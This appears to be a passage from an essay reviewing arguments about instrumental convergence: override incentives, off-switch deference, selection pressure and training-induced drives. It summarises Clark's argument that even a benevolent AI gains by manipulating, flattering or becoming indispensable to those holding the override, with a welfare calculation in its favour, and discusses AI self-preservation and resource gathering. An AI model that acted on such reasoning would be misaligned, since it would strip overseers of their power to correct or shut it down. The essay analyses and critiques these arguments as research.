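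*Against Instrumental Convergence*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that an agent maximising a simple utility function would usually protect itself and gather resources, but claims that the thesis wrongly assumes agents must have goals. It argues that most possible minds aren't maximisers in the usual sense, which agrees with Shah's point that a utility function can describe any behaviour. But counting possible minds has the same limitation as counting possible goals. Companies don't choose either at random, so minds that pursue goals could be common among AI products even if they are rare among possible minds.

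### A discount on every goal

Clark tries to avoid counting goals. In a preprint from August 2026, he argues that people's power to override an AI system lowers the value the system can expect from almost any goal, including harmless ones. If v is the probability that someone steps in and L is the value lost if they do, the expected loss is v × L. When v and L are both positive, the system would gain by making an override less likely, other things being equal. Clark uses this argument to answer Gallow. It doesn't assume any distribution over goals, so disputes about which distribution is right don't affect it.

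The direction of the incentive is the same for nearly every goal, but its size varies. Suppose people have a steady 5% chance each year of overriding a system, and an override wipes out whatever it was trying to achieve. A goal that takes ten years to complete then has a 40% chance of being lost to an override. The chance is about six in a million for a task that takes an hour, and less than two in a hundred million for an answer that takes ten seconds. With no goal, the duration is zero and so is the risk. Clark may be right about how little a goal's content matters, but its duration greatly affects the size of the incentive. He concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction.

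His more original claim is that an AI whose goal is human welfare could still make sure that nobody ever uses the override. Such an AI can't achieve its goal by killing everyone, which reassures many people, but it could persuade the people in charge, flatter them, or become too useful to switch off, so that they keep their formal authority but never exercise it.

Clark argues that the harm manipulation does to its targets would not deter a benevolent system, because there are too few of them. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people held the override, destroying their welfare completely would reduce total welfare by a millionth. Manipulation that protected 1% of what the system hopes to achieve for everybody would then do 10,000 times as much good as harm. Under Clark's assumptions, such manipulation stops being worthwhile only when at least 1% of the population, or 80 million people, hold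 the override.

That result depends on adding up welfare person by person and assuming that only the overseers are harmed. The second assumption is doubtful, because people generally care whether those who act on their behalf are acting freely. If manipulating the overseers left everyone in the world 1% worse off, the harm would cancel the benefit. Clark also sets the value of full success equal to humanity's total welfare, and acknowledges that he stipulates this rather than deriving it from evidence.

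The most important of his conditions is that the system holds its goal as *settled*. It doesn't think it could learn anything from an override about what it ought to be doing, or that an override could correct a mistake in how it is doing it. Earlier work on off switches shows how much changes without this condition. Suppose a system thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead without letting her intervene is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If she can tell a good plan from a bad one and stops only the bad ones, letting her use the off switch is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

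If the user misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad plans, leaving the decision to her is worth 8 − 12e, so the system should still defer as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time. A system that was certain its plan was good would expect 10 from going ahead and only 10(1 − e) from deferring, so any chance of her making a mistake would give it a reason to bypass the switch. Clark accepts that uncertain systems fall outside his argument, and so do systems with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Some researchers are trying to design systems with incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown.

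A system with no goal is a third exception, but it is less stable than the other two because a harness can give it a goal at any time. If the harness also treats that goal as settled, Clark's discount applies to the harness and the model together.

### When a means becomes an end

In all of these arguments, staying in existence and gaining resources are means to something else. The 2026 LessWrong essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, claims instead that "what begin as means under selection harden into ends", and that the final end is intelligence itself. The essay accepts that very strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't make a system kind. But it disputes that a system which keeps improving itself would keep pursuing a goal as trivial as making paperclips, the stock example in this literature.

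One reason the essay gives is that a trivial goal is a burden. People have a workable idea of what a paperclip is, but a system whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep working out what counted as one. Meanwhile, it would be competing with systems that pursued knowledge and capability directly. The essay also appeals to human history. An urge to see what lay in the next valley once helped people find food, and it later led their descendants to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, for reasons unrelated to food.

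An older Alignment Forum entry, *Instrumental goals equally tractable*, already responds to the point about burdens. A system that gathers resources to make paperclips does nearly all the same work as one that gathers them for their own sake. Both have to explore space, design probes and build factories. Any competent planner already checks that each step doesn't spoil the later ones, so including one more step at the end adds little work. Even if the checks took 5% more computation, a system that cared about paperclips would readily accept that.

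This is a good reply to the claim that a capable paperclip maker is impossible or badly designed, but a less good one to a claim about competition. A system may be willing to accept the burden of extra checks, but that doesn't settle whether it would survive among rivals without them. If a rival's resources grow by 10% a year and the checks reduce the paperclip maker's growth to 9.5%, then from an equal start the rival will have about 1.6 times the paperclip maker's resources after a century and 95 times after a thousand years. A handicap this small would decide the competition only after a very long time.

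The competition might not go on that long. As the essay acknowledges, a system with a trivial goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent anyone else from competing. The essay's answer is that the winner could never stop being intelligent, because it would still have to repair itself, control its successors and watch for threats it couldn't foresee. That is probably true, but it shows only that intelligence would remain useful to the winner, not that the winner would want it for its own sake.

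The essay also calls it odd that a system could be clever enough to conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. But the system could notice this and still pursue the goal. People know that they evolved to love their children because it helped spread genes, and few love them any less for knowing this.

Selection also doesn't always favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. Small programs that copy themselves easily and borrow useful tricks from one another might outcompete a few brilliant ones in the same way. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. The essay also lists results that would count against it, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets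 as their understanding of the world changes, or narrow-minded agents that regularly beat agents seeking intelligence.

A more modest version of the claim is that ordinary training could give an agent a standing drive that its developers never wrote in. If a company uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on a hundred kinds of task in equal numbers, a habit that helps with only one kind is strengthened in 1% of the training, whereas a habit that helps with all of them, such as collecting information or tools before starting, is strengthened throughout. The agent might then keep collecting things it has no use for. Although every training task had an end, the habit would have no stopping point, and it would become a standing drive if it came to organise the agent's behaviour around getting more of something. Instrumental convergence would then apply to the agent even though its developers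 had given it only short tasks.

The useless keys GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collected in its mazes may be a small example, though that habit probably came from imitating human writing. The model showed no sign of wanting to protect itself to collect more keys, but the experiment gave it no opportunity to try.
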